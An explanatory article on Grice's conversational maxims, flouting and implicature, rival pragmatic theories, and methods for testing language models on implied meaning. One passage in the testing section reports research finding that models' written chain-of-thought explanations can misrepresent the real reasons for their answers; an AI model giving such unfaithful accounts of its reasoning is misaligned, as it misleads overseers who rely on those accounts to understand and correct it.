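# Grice's conversational maxims as a test of whether language models recover what a speaker means

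## What are Grice's maxims, and what does it mean to flout one?

Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan now knows that she is not going, even though her sentence doesn't literally mean that. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, which credits the philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) with the first systematic study of cases where a speaker means something other than what the sentence means. Grice called such an indirect meaning an implicature. He argued that hearers can work it out because speakers and hearers share certain expectations, called maxims, that speakers will be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

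A speaker can also break a maxim openly and on purpose to convey something, which Grice called flouting. Linguists and computer scientists use such cases to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a right answer seems to require more than knowing what the words mean. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the dispute depends on distinctions that Grice drew half a century ago.

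### The cooperative principle and the four maxims

Grice first presented the theory in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Linguists cite Grice (1975), *Logic and Conversation*, which Harvard University Press reprinted in 1989 in the collection *Studies in the Way of Words*. Grice observes that people who converse usually share a purpose, or at least a direction that both accept. The purpose may be definite, as when two people plan a journey, or loose, as in a casual chat, but at each stage some remarks would be out of place. From this he draws the cooperative principle, that a speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose or direction of the talk calls for at that point. He offers it as a rough principle that holds other things being equal.

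Grice divides the more specific expectations under the cooperative principle into four groups. For each, he gives a parallel from practical work, such as mending a car or baking a cake.

| Maxim | What a speaker should do | Grice's parallel outside talk |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Try to say what is true: (1) say nothing you believe to be false; (2) say nothing for which you lack adequate evidence | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt |
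| Quantity | (1) Give as much information as the exchange requires; (2) give no more than that | A mechanic who needs four screws expects four, and neither two nor six |
| Relation | Be relevant | A cook in the middle of mixing does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, which might help later |
| Manner | Be clear: (1) avoid obscurity; (2) avoid ambiguity; (3) be brief; (4) be orderly | A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it |

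The groups of maxims are not equally important. A long-winded speaker earns milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false, and Grice wonders whether the first maxim of Quality belongs on the list, since the others seem to apply only once a hearer takes the speaker to be truthful. He keeps it because it generates implicatures in much the same way as the others. He also has doubts about the second maxim of Quantity, because saying too much may merely waste time, and where it does mislead, the real fault may be irrelevance. Grice admits that the simple-looking maxim "Be relevant" raises questions that give him a good deal of trouble, including what kinds of relevance there are and how people legitimately change the subject. Manner differs from the other groups because it concerns how a speaker says something. Grice deliberately leaves out "Be polite", which also shapes talk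 and can give rise to unstated meanings, because he sees no special connection between it and the purposes that talk serves.

The maxims are phrased as commands, but Grice is interested in why hearers presume that speakers will follow them. One explanation, which he calls dull but adequate at a certain level, is that people do follow them, having learned to in childhood. He also wanted to find a reason for people to follow them. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the understanding between two people who start working on a car together, but quarrels and letters do not fit that model. He finally proposed that if people care about the goals of conversation, they must have an interest in exchanges that broadly follow the maxims, though he was not certain he could establish even this.

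Critics have gone further and questioned whether a hearer must presume a common purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor in a bank robbery trial asks the defendant if he went to the bank on the date of the crime. He answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day," and so implicates that he was not at the bank, although nobody in the courtroom supposes that he shares the prosecutor's aims. People also write ironically in private journals, where there is no conversation to cooperate in. Such cases are evidence against the need to presume a common purpose. The courtroom case still requires a weaker presumption, since the jury can infer that the defendant was not at the bank only by taking his remark as an answer to the question. Linguists are still revising the scheme. Schwellenbach's *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* reworks both the cooperative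 principle and the maxims, partly to deal with circular dependencies among them.

### Violating, opting out, clashing and flouting

Speakers often fail to fulfil a maxim, and what a hearer may conclude depends on how they fail. Grice distinguishes four cases.

Suppose Barb says "I have to work" when she knows her evening is free. She has quietly broken the maxim of Quality and is relying on Alan not to notice. This is a violation, and Grice says a speaker who does this is liable to mislead. A speaker can also mislead without lying. If Barb does have to work until eight but plans to go to the party at nine, what she says is true, but Alan still comes away with a false belief.

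A speaker can instead opt out of a maxim by making it plain that he will not cooperate as it requires, as in "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." *Grice's maxims*, a University of Edinburgh course page, counts the milder "This may just be a rumor, but..." as opting out of Quality, because the speaker warns the hearer not to expect good evidence.

Maxims can also clash, so that a speaker cannot fulfil one without breaking another. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them, who would like to visit a friend on the way, asks where the friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less informative than the planning requires. If the speaker is cooperating, he probably lacks the evidence for a more exact answer, and so he implicates that he does not know which town the friend lives in.

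The last case is flouting, in which a speaker blatantly fails to fulfil a maxim. For example, a man's close friend, X, has betrayed one of the man's secrets to a business rival. The man says, "X is a fine friend," to people who know this. He is not opting out, no other maxim forces the remark on him, and it is too plainly false to be an attempt to deceive anyone. The audience therefore looks for another thought he could be expressing, and settles on the opposite of the one he pretended to express.

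A speaker can flout any of the maxims. The University of Edinburgh gives examples for Quantity and Relation. A student who is asked whether she took a course in pragmatics and liked it flouts Quantity by replying "Well, I took it", which is openly less than the question called for. A woman flouts Relation by answering a marriage proposal with "Oh, look at the time". For Manner, Grice describes a reviewer who could have written that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home" but instead writes that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". On Grice's account, metaphor, understatement and exaggeration flout Quality, like irony.

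Flouting a maxim differs from lying and from making a mistake because the speaker breaks the maxim openly. A liar needs the hearer to miss the falsehood, while an ironist needs the hearer to notice it and to see that the speaker meant it to be noticed. A speaker who is simply mistaken intends neither. Northern Virginia Community College's *Violating vs. flouting a maxim*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with two short conversations. In one, Bo says that he lives in Ottawa and a moment later that he lives in Toronto. Aya can't tell what he means, and they have to sort out the facts before they can go on. In the other, Bo asks whether the Toronto that Aya visited was the one in Ontario, and Aya replies, "No, Toronto, Saskatchewan." Both know that Saskatchewan has no such city. Bo can tell that Aya is being deliberately and openly false, so he takes her to mean "yes, obviously".

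A hearer therefore cannot tell from the words alone which case they face. "I live in Toronto" could be a lie, a slip or a joke, depending on what speaker and hearer know and on what each knows about the other. The breach is also not always as obvious as Grice's examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a truck driver in a blizzard who ironically radios a dispatcher in sunny Denver that "the weather's lovely". The dispatcher may have no independent way of knowing what his weather is like, in which case she could easily take him literally.

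A speaker can implicate something without flouting a maxim. When a stranded motorist says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner", Grice holds that the passer-by has broken no maxim. The remark is relevant as long as the garage is open and has petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that both are true, or at least may be. Barb's reply about work is the same kind of case, because its connection with Alan's question is plain. Test-makers do not always separate such replies from floutings, although a hearer has to explain an apparent violation when a maxim is flouted and otherwise only has to supply what was left unsaid.

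### What is said, and the kinds of implicature

An implicature goes beyond what is said, so the theory needs an account of saying. Grice ties what is said closely to the conventional meaning of the words. Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion can work out part of what a speaker said with "He is in the grip of a vice": some male person or animal either could not rid himself of a bad trait or had part of his body caught in a tool. To work out the rest, a hearer needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker spoke, and which sense of "vice" the speaker meant. What is said is the content that the words and grammar determine once the hearer has settled references and ambiguities. An ironist does not mean that content. To cover irony, Grice speaks of someone who says, or "makes as if to say", one thing and means another.

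Some implicatures, called conventional implicatures, come directly from the meaning of a word. Grice's example is "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker says that the man is English and that he is brave, but only indicates, through the word "therefore", that his bravery follows from his being English. Grice does not think the utterance would be strictly false if it didn't follow. The philosopher Kent Bach rejects the category, arguing that speakers simply say these things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*. A conversational implicature depends on the conversation. If Alan had asked Barb what she was doing today, her answer "I have to work" would not have implied anything about a party.

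Conversational implicatures can also be divided into particularised and generalised ones, according to how much they depend on context. Barb's is particularised because it depends on Alan's question and some knowledge of parties. A generalised implicature arises from a particular wording in most contexts. If someone says that a man went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door, hearers assume that the house was not his own. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, but in reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it suggests that the speaker does not know. The examples of flouting above are all particularised, which makes them attractive for testing. A model could learn what "some" usually implies from its frequent use in text, whereas "Oh, look at the time" means "no" only in answer to certain questions.

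### The marks of a conversational implicature

Grice argues that a hearer must be able to work out a conversational implicature from the words, the context, background knowledge and the presumption that the speaker is cooperating. If a hearer grasps an unstated meaning by intuition, Grice does not count it as a conversational implicature unless an argument from these premises could replace the intuition. The hearer does not have to go through the argument. Recognising what a speaker implies is commonly automatic and effortless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A quick answer with no visible reasoning is therefore not evidence that a person or a model has failed to understand.

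A speaker can also cancel an implicature by withdrawing or weakening it without contradicting what was said. If Barb had added "But I might be able to leave early", she would not have implicated that she was staying away. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" can cancel the implicature that not all do by adding "Indeed, all do." Context can also cancel an implicature, as when everyone present knows that the speaker tends to understate things. Conventional implicatures are hard to cancel. For example, nobody can say that a man is English and therefore brave and then take back the suggestion that his bravery follows from his being English. Cancellation is therefore a test of whether a meaning comes from the words or from the conversation, and experimenters have begun to use it on language models.

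Rewording usually leaves an implicature intact. Barb could have said "I'm on shift that evening", and Alan would have drawn the same conclusion, because he reasons from what she said and not from how she phrased it. Manner is an exception because it concerns how something is said. "Miss X sang" and "Miss X produced a series of sounds" report nearly the same event, but the reviewer's insult depends entirely on the choice of the longer phrase and disappears if the shorter one is used. Rewording can also remove an implicature when a speaker uses a word to show what the word is. If "This is a widgeon" answers a question about the bird's English name, translating it into German loses the implicature that the name is "widgeon".

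Implicatures can also be indeterminate, which makes it hard to mark answers right or wrong. An implicature is whatever the hearer must suppose in order to keep the speaker cooperative, and often several suppositions would do. When a speaker in Grice's example says that a friend who works at a bank "hasn't been to prison yet", he may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice says the implicature in such cases is the whole open-ended set of alternatives, and is indeterminate to that extent. A reply can also carry two meanings at once. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks "Is there another pint of milk?" and the answer, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes", conveys both that the milk has run out and that more is on its way. Test writers have to simplify such cases to fit a multiple-choice question with a single correct option.

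### How researchers test a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it selects a next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

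Developers first train a model to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, correcting it after each wrong prediction. The resulting base model can continue any text but has had no special training in following requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they then train it on pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred. Many current models get additional training on multi-step problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, to improve their reasoning. A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the finished model.

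A test question on implicature is a prompt too. It might hold the exchange between Alan and Barb and ask what Barb meant, with "She is not going to the party" and "She has a job" among the answers. One way to score it is to compute how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation of the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the standard formula, in which the score of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each token conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

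score(answer) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

Scores are negative, and the answer nearest to zero wins. Two biases come with this. Each additional token lowers the sum, so short answers have an advantage, and some answers are likely whatever the question. Researchers correct for the first by dividing the score by the length of the answer. For the second they subtract the logarithm of the answer's probability without the question, which is the answer prior:

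corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

The scoring method can change whether the same model gets an item right, as some invented figures show. Suppose "She has a job" scores −9 after the question and −8 without it, while the correct answer, "She is not going to the party", scores −11 and −16. On raw scores, the model gets the item wrong. Dividing by the number of characters, 13 and 29, gives about −0.69 and −0.38, which makes the model right. Subtracting the score without the question gives −1 and +5, which makes it right by a wide margin.

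The other common method lists the answers in the prompt under letters and compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. The prompt shows the model all the answers, but their order may affect the result, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) ran each lettered question a second time with the options reversed. Qian and colleagues found that scoring the full answer text works better for smaller models, while lettered options become more competitive as models grow. They also tested six Norwegian models, each with two billion parameters, on two complete set-ups that differed in this and several other choices. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite order.

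Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, therefore ranks answers by probability for open models and prompts closed ones to write an answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over a hundred languages, uses probabilities for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones. The two kinds of measurement can disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared them on grammar, word prediction and plausibility, using models of that time. For instance, they might compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", then ask the model which word was more likely to come next. Reading the probabilities generally gave results as good as prompting or better. A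 model that fails when asked may therefore still have the knowledge being tested, though this is less certain for today's far more capable models.

A model may answer immediately or first write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Researchers can ask for this reasoning in the prompt, and models with additional training in reasoning commonly produce it unasked. The text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Hu and Levy point to work by Turpin and colleagues, also from 2023, in which these explanations systematically misrepresented the reasons behind a model's prediction. If a model writes that Barb is breaking the maxim of Relation and then picks the right option, we can't conclude from the text alone that recognizing the violation led it to that option.

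### Two uses of the word "flouting"

Machine-learning researchers often use "flouting" more broadly than Grice did. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) study language models that have to build a Lego structure together, with each instructor seeing only one side of it. They count an instructor that reports the wrong colour for a block as flouting Quality. They say that they are following a common practice in their field, attribute no intention to the models, and include "accidental rule-breaking" under the term. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses "flouted" and "violated" interchangeably. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) gives "Some students passed the exam" as an example of flouting Quantity, because it implies that not all did. On Grice's account this is an ordinary generalised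 implicature, since a speaker who knows that only some passed, and says so, has given the right amount of information and broken no maxim.

The difference affects what a score measures. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) examines models trained on small amounts of text, and builds on a test that Surian and colleagues devised in 1996 to compare children with autism or language impairments with other children. The original test has 25 short conversations, five for each of five maxims; Quantity is split into two maxims, and Politeness replaces Manner. A child or model does well by noticing that a reply is defective, and the defective replies have no further meaning to recover. The man who calls his betrayer a fine friend does mean something further, which a listener who noticed only the falsehood would miss. From here on, "flouting" means breaking a maxim openly, so that the hearer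 notices and looks for a further meaning. "Violation" means a covert or accidental breach, from which the hearer can draw no such meaning. A note marks results from studies that call both "flouting".

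## How does a hearer get from a flouted maxim to what the speaker meant?

Someone who hears "X is a fine friend" and knows that X has betrayed the speaker can tell at once that the speaker doesn't believe it, but still has to work out what the speaker does mean. Grice described a general pattern of reasoning for this, which later theorists have tried to repair or replace.

### Working out the recommendation letter

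In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a testimonial for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Grice requires that both sides have the same words, context and background knowledge available, and that both know or assume this. Applied to the letter, his pattern runs as follows:

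1. The teacher has said that the pupil has excellent English and attends regularly.
2. There is no reason to think that the teacher has stopped cooperating. If he did not want to help, he need not have written at all.
3. He could have said more, because he taught the pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. He must therefore have something to convey that he is reluctant to write down. This makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.
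4. He knows that the reader can work this out, and knows that the reader knows he knows it.
5. He has done nothing to stop the reader from thinking it.
6. So he intends the reader to think that the pupil is no good at philosophy, or is at least willing to let the reader think so, and this is what he implicates.

The second and third steps rule out the other ways of failing a maxim. The teacher is not opting out, and he does not lack evidence, as the man who answered "Somewhere in the South of France" probably did. The fourth step rules out accidents. A teacher who did not realise how uninformative his letter looked might give the reader grounds for doubting the pupil, but he would not be implicating anything. The third step depends heavily on background knowledge. If the pupil had applied to be a hotel porter, the same two sentences could pass as a decent reference, because employers don't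 expect a porter's reference to discuss his ability in philosophy.

With irony, the third step is instead to find a thought closely related to the one the speaker pretends to express. For "X is a fine friend", Grice takes the most obvious candidate to be the contradictory. The contradictory doesn't work for every open falsehood. "You are the cream in my coffee" is false of any human being, so its contradictory is a truism, and the hearer looks for some way in which the person resembles cream. A speaker can also use this sentence to combine metaphor and irony, so that the hearer first reaches "You are my pride and joy" and then "You are my bane."

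Grice thinks real floutings of the maxim of Relation are rare, but he gives an example set at a genteel tea party. One guest calls Mrs X an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest says the weather has been delightful this summer. Grice says the second guest has blatantly refused to make his remark relevant to the first one, and so implicates that nobody should discuss the first remark and, perhaps more specifically, that the first guest has committed a social gaffe.

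The review of Miss X's "series of sounds" flouts Manner. A reader will ask why the reviewer used this wordy phrase instead of "sang". Presumably he wants to mark some striking difference between her performance and ordinary singing, and the first difference that comes to mind is that she sang hideously. The reviewer can foresee that the reader will think of this. A speaker can also flout Manner by being obscure. If two adults talk in deliberately obscure terms in front of a child, each can gather that the other wants to keep the matter from the child.

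### What it is to recover an intention

In the last step of the pattern, the hearer attributes an intention to the speaker. Grice had worked out what kind of intention this has to be in an earlier paper, *Meaning* (Grice, 1957), which starts from two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken. Somebody means something by the rings, and Grice asks what that involves.

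To mean something by an act, a person must do more than intend it to produce a belief. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene to mislead the detective intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything. Wanting the intention to be recognised isn't enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he still hasn't told her so, because the head is proof enough on its own.

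Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Imagine showing a husband a photograph of his wife being unduly familiar with another man. He would become suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will affect him only if he thinks that someone drew it to inform him, and wasn't just doodling. On Grice's account, then, a speaker means that something is the case if he intends:

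- the hearer to believe it;
- the hearer to recognise this intention; and
- this recognition to be part of what leads the hearer to believe it.

The intended effect can also be an action. A policeman who waves at a car means that the driver should stop, but a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way need not mean anything. Recognising the speaker's intention must also give the hearer a reason to respond, not merely cause a reaction. If a man blushed whenever he recognised a particular grunt as a signal to blush, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything. Grice also excludes a speaker's further aims from what the speaker means, such as getting a man to do something by telling him a piece of news. He denies that speakers usually plan any of this consciously.

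Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, notes that some later writers adopted Grice's theory of conversation but ignored or rejected his account of meaning. Neale finds the two more interesting together, and thinks one could argue that the account of meaning includes the account of conversation.

On the 1957 account, to recover the speaker's intention a hearer must identify the belief or action that the speaker is openly trying to bring about, and treat the utterance as an attempt to bring it about. A person can reach the right belief without doing this. A clerk who has noticed that short testimonials usually accompany weak candidates will also conclude that the pupil is no good, but he treats the letter's brevity as a sign, the way a doctor treats spots as a sign of illness. If the teacher had apologised for writing briefly because of a broken wrist, the clerk would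 still mark the pupil down, but the ordinary reader would not.

Grice thinks hearers identify the intentions behind speech much as they identify those behind other actions. They presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey with those words. When in doubt, they ask which intention would fit the speaker's evident purpose. For example, if a man at a fire calls for a "pump", they can infer that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

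### Do the maxims pick out one meaning?

Grice's 1975 pattern is stricter because the hearer must conclude that the speaker *could not* be cooperating unless he had a certain thought. In *Determinacy and calculability*, the philosopher Wayne Davis (2010) calls this the determinacy condition and points out that hearers can work out implicatures in Grice's way only if it holds. Davis thinks it often fails. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, which sets out the objection at length, so its accounts of the replies and of rival theories come from a critic of Grice's theory.

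The difficulty already arises with the testimonial. The reader could just as well keep assuming that the teacher is cooperating by supposing that the pupil is a brilliant philosopher who steals from his colleagues. An employer would also want to know this, and a teacher might also not want to write it down.

Davis makes the same point about the truck driver in the blizzard who radios that the weather is lovely. If the dispatcher knows that this is false, she knows that he means something else, but metaphor also involves saying what is false. He could be using "the weather" for the mood in the cab and telling her that he and his partner are getting on well. Similarly, a commentator who says that Iraq was George W. Bush's Vietnam may mean that the United States lost, that it went to war for misguided reasons, or even that the war was worth fighting although it did not achieve all its aims.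 Each of these would be a useful contribution to a conversation. Grice had conceded that the list of possible explanations may be open, and Davis thinks this amounts to giving up the determinacy condition.

A related objection is that the reasoning yields implicatures that nobody hears. On the usual derivation, a speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" could have made the stronger statement that all do, and would have if it were true, so he implicates that not all do. But "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" are also stronger, and hearers don't take him to be denying them. A further puzzle comes from Grice's own example, in which "Somewhere in the South of France" implicates that the speaker doesn't know the town. By the same reasoning, "Some athletes smoke" should convey that the speaker doesn't know whether all do. It sometimes does, but the maxim of Quantity alone doesn't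 determine when.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies from philosophers. Saul and Green suggested treating implicature as a norm, so that the term covers only what a speaker properly implicates. Davis answers that a person who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that he did not eat them all, that he does not know whether he did, or, as an understatement, that he ate every one. Blome-Tillmann proposed using Grice's pattern only as a criterion for implicatures, not to predict or explain them. Davis replies that a criterion is not much use if it lets in false cases and misses real ones.

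Rysiew proposes weakening the condition so that the hearer has to show only that the speaker *probably* has the thought in question, which makes the reasoning an inference to the best explanation. Davis objects, correctly, that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence does not favour it over the alternatives. But a hearer then has no good way of finding the implicature and may well misunderstand, so Rysiew's version still works as an account of how hearers succeed. It also fits what Grice wrote about the pump, though it requires giving up the claim that the maxims generate the meaning by themselves.

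Davis's own account is similar. He thinks that hearers infer what a speaker implicates as they infer other intentions, and that a general tendency to cooperate is one piece of evidence among several. Other evidence includes tone of voice, the speaker's past behavior, and familiarity with irony, understatement and other common forms, which people pick up along with their native language. If he is right, a language model that relies on the many similar ironic remarks in its training data uses a kind of evidence that people also use. It would differ from a human hearer if it failed to weigh that evidence against the particular speaker and situation.

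### Fewer principles: Horn and Levinson

Some linguists kept Grice's approach but tried to reduce the number of principles. Laurence Horn kept Quality and replaced the other three groups of maxims with two principles that limit each other. The Q principle is that a speaker should say as much as he can, and the R principle is that he should say no more than he must. Q lets a hearer infer that a stronger statement is false, since the speaker would otherwise have made it. R lets the hearer fill in what the speaker did not need to say.

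These inferences run in opposite directions. "He entered a house" suggests, by Q, that the house was not his own, while "He broke a finger" suggests, by R, that the finger *was* his own. Horn also observed that speakers tend to use a short, ordinary expression for the usual situation and a longer one for an unusual situation. "She stopped the machine" suggests that she pressed the switch, while "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did something else, perhaps kicking it.

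Stephen Levinson adopted similar principles and added a third, M, for such marked expressions, because Q and R concern what a speaker says, not how. When the principles conflict, he gave Q precedence over M, and M over R. The linguist Yan Huang generally gives R precedence until a contrasting expression triggers an inference from Q.

Critics accept that Horn identified two real patterns of interpretation, but they object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that his principles do not predict which pattern will apply. Q and R do not explain why hearers assume that the finger is the man's own but that the house is not. If Q always took precedence, "He broke a finger" should suggest that the finger was someone else's. The rule about longer expressions also has exceptions. For example, "adult female horse" usually suggests nothing that "mare" does not.

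Horn's Q principle explains the testimonial fairly well, because a teacher who could have praised the pupil's philosophy would have done so. It explains irony less well, because the ironic speaker flouts Quality, which Horn kept as a separate maxim.

### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, set out in a 1986 book, is a more radical change because it replaces all the maxims with a claim about how minds work. Unger and Buschmeier (2025) give a sympathetic account of it in *Conversational Implicatures*. In the theory's technical sense, an input is more relevant the more it improves a person's picture of the world and the less effort it takes to process. People tend to attend to whatever is most relevant. Someone who openly addresses another person asks for attention, which gives the hearer grounds to presume that the utterance is worth the effort and is as relevant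 as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow.

A hearer can therefore take the interpretation that comes most easily to mind and check whether it is as relevant as he has reason to expect. If it is, he stops and accepts it as what the speaker meant. If not, he tries the next.

In Unger and Buschmeier's example, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter expects an answer about coffee, and coffee is the first energizing drink that comes to mind because he has just mentioned it. He concludes that Mary doesn't want coffee, since it is an energizing drink. This answers his question, so he can stop. With a little more effort he could also conclude that she doesn't want cola or tea, though with less confidence that she meant him to. Sperber and Wilson would call the first conclusion a strong implicature and the others weak,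 with no sharp line between the two kinds. Peter may use the weak ones when he decides what to offer Mary instead.

The theory offers an answer to the determinacy objection. The hearer can stop at the first interpretation that is relevant enough, without showing that it is the only one that would make the speaker cooperative. The theory also allows for an open list of further meanings, since weak implicatures can continue with no clear cutoff.

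Relevance theorists also deny that hearers first establish what is said and then reason from it to an implicature. When Lisa declines an invitation to supper with "I've eaten", the hearer takes her to mean that she has eaten supper this evening, and works this out together with the conclusion that she has a good reason to decline. Unger and Buschmeier infer that hearers never have to work out the literal meaning of the whole utterance as a separate stage. On this view, a hearer can understand an ironic remark without first noticing a breach of Quality. Sperber and Wilson think that an ironist expresses a wry, sceptical or mocking attitude to the thought, rather than simply meaning the opposite of his words, which they think would be an irrational way of making a point.

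The main weakness of relevance theory is that nobody can measure relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mental effort has no unit, and that any utterance with true implications has infinitely many. This makes it hard to predict even that Barb means she is not going to Paul's party when she answers "I have to work". The theory allows for a speaker's preferences, and she might have preferred to dodge the question. Levinson complained that the theory's explanations come after the fact, as Grice's do. Unger and Buschmeier's computer model does not remove the difficulty, because the experimenter writes the candidate interpretations and decides how easily each comes to mind. The model can show what follows from an ordering but not why hearers have that ordering.

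### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Grice's idea mathematically. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker who is reasoning about a simpler listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out its three formulas. The sign ∝ in them means "proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for every option, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

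The literal listener believes whatever he hears, and rules out every state of the world in which the utterance would be false:

L₀(state | utterance) ∝ P(state) × truth(utterance, state)

Here P(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and truth is 1 or 0.

The speaker knows the state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it at little cost:

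S₁(utterance | state) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(state | utterance) − cost(utterance)])

The number α stands for the speaker's rationality. The higher it is, the more reliably he picks the best utterance.

The pragmatic listener asks in which states such a speaker would have been likely to say what he said:

L₁(state | utterance) ∝ P(state) × S₁(utterance | state)

"Some athletes smoke" can be modelled with only two possible states, equally likely beforehand. Either all athletes smoke, or some do and some don't. The speaker can say "some" or "all", with no penalty for either, and α is 1. Because "some" is literally true in both states, the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the listener hears "all", they are certain that all athletes smoke.

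With α at 1 and no costs, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the speaker's preference for an utterance is the probability that the literal listener would give to the true state. If all athletes smoke, this probability is 0.5 for "some" and 1 for "all". Dividing each by their total of 1.5 gives the speaker a 1/3 probability of saying "some" and a 2/3 probability of saying "all". If not all smoke, "all" is false, and he always says "some".

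The pragmatic listener who hears "some" multiplies these probabilities by the priors. He gets 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, for "all smoke", and 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, for "not all smoke". Dividing each result by their sum gives 0.25 and 0.75.

| State | Literal listener, after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smoke | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
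| Some but not all smoke | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The implicature is a matter of degree. With α at 2, a speaker who knows that all smoke says "some" only one time in five, and the listener's confidence in "not all" rises to about 0.83. That confidence also depends on the listener's prior beliefs. If the pragmatic listener starts 90% sure that all athletes smoke, "some" raises his probability for "not all" from 0.1 to only 0.25. Scontras and colleagues would still say that the speaker has conveyed "not all", because the listener now finds it more likely than he would have on a literal reading.

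Human listeners can draw an implicature even when it conflicts with what they know about the world. Judith Degen and colleagues told people that someone had thrown marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Marbles almost always sink, yet the participants concluded that not all of them had. To account for this, the researchers let the listener in their model revise his prior beliefs and suspect that the situation was unusual.

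Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula contains versions of three of Grice's groups of maxims. The truth value corresponds to Quality, the preference for utterances that rule out more states corresponds to Quantity, and the cost corresponds to Manner. Relation has no term of its own in the basic model.

Unger and Buschmeier object that a speaker who plans for the literal listener would be naive, and that it is unclear how this listener fits into Grice's pattern. The objection is stronger if the formulas are supposed to describe steps in a hearer's mind than if they only describe what it would be reasonable for a hearer to conclude.

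### Why the basic model cannot produce irony

Suppose that X is a bad friend and the speaker knows it. "X is a fine friend" is then false, so a literal listener who hears it gives zero probability to X being a bad friend. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the exponential of that is zero, so the speaker never says "X is a fine friend" of a bad friend. The pragmatic listener multiplies his prior probability that X is a bad friend by that zero. However sure he was that X was a bad friend, he must now conclude that X is a fine one, unless he had already ruled that out completely. The speaker in this model never says what he knows to be false, so he cannot flout Quality.

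In 2014 Justine Kao and colleagues repaired the model by giving the speaker a choice of goals. Scontras and colleagues explain the repair with the example of a man who says he paid a million dollars for a coffee. He may want to convey the price, his feelings about it, or both. If he wants to convey only his feelings, it doesn't matter that the literal listener gets the price wrong, because that listener will still correctly believe that he was unhappy about it. Under the new formula, the speaker succeeds when the literal listener is right about whatever the speaker wants to convey. The pragmatic listener has to infer the man's goal as well as the price and the man's feelings. This listener knows nobody pays a million dollars for coffee, and so concludes that the man is talking about his feelings and that the coffee cost more than usual, perhaps seven dollars.

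This produces exaggeration but not yet irony. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, ran the model on the sentence "The weather is terrible". The model's listener took the sentence as an exaggeration when the weather was probably bad, but literally when it was probably amazing, even though the speaker's goal could now be to convey feelings. The model distinguished only positive from negative feelings, so a pleased speaker who called a lovely day "terrible" would give the literal listener false beliefs about both the weather and the speaker's feelings. He therefore has no reason to say it.

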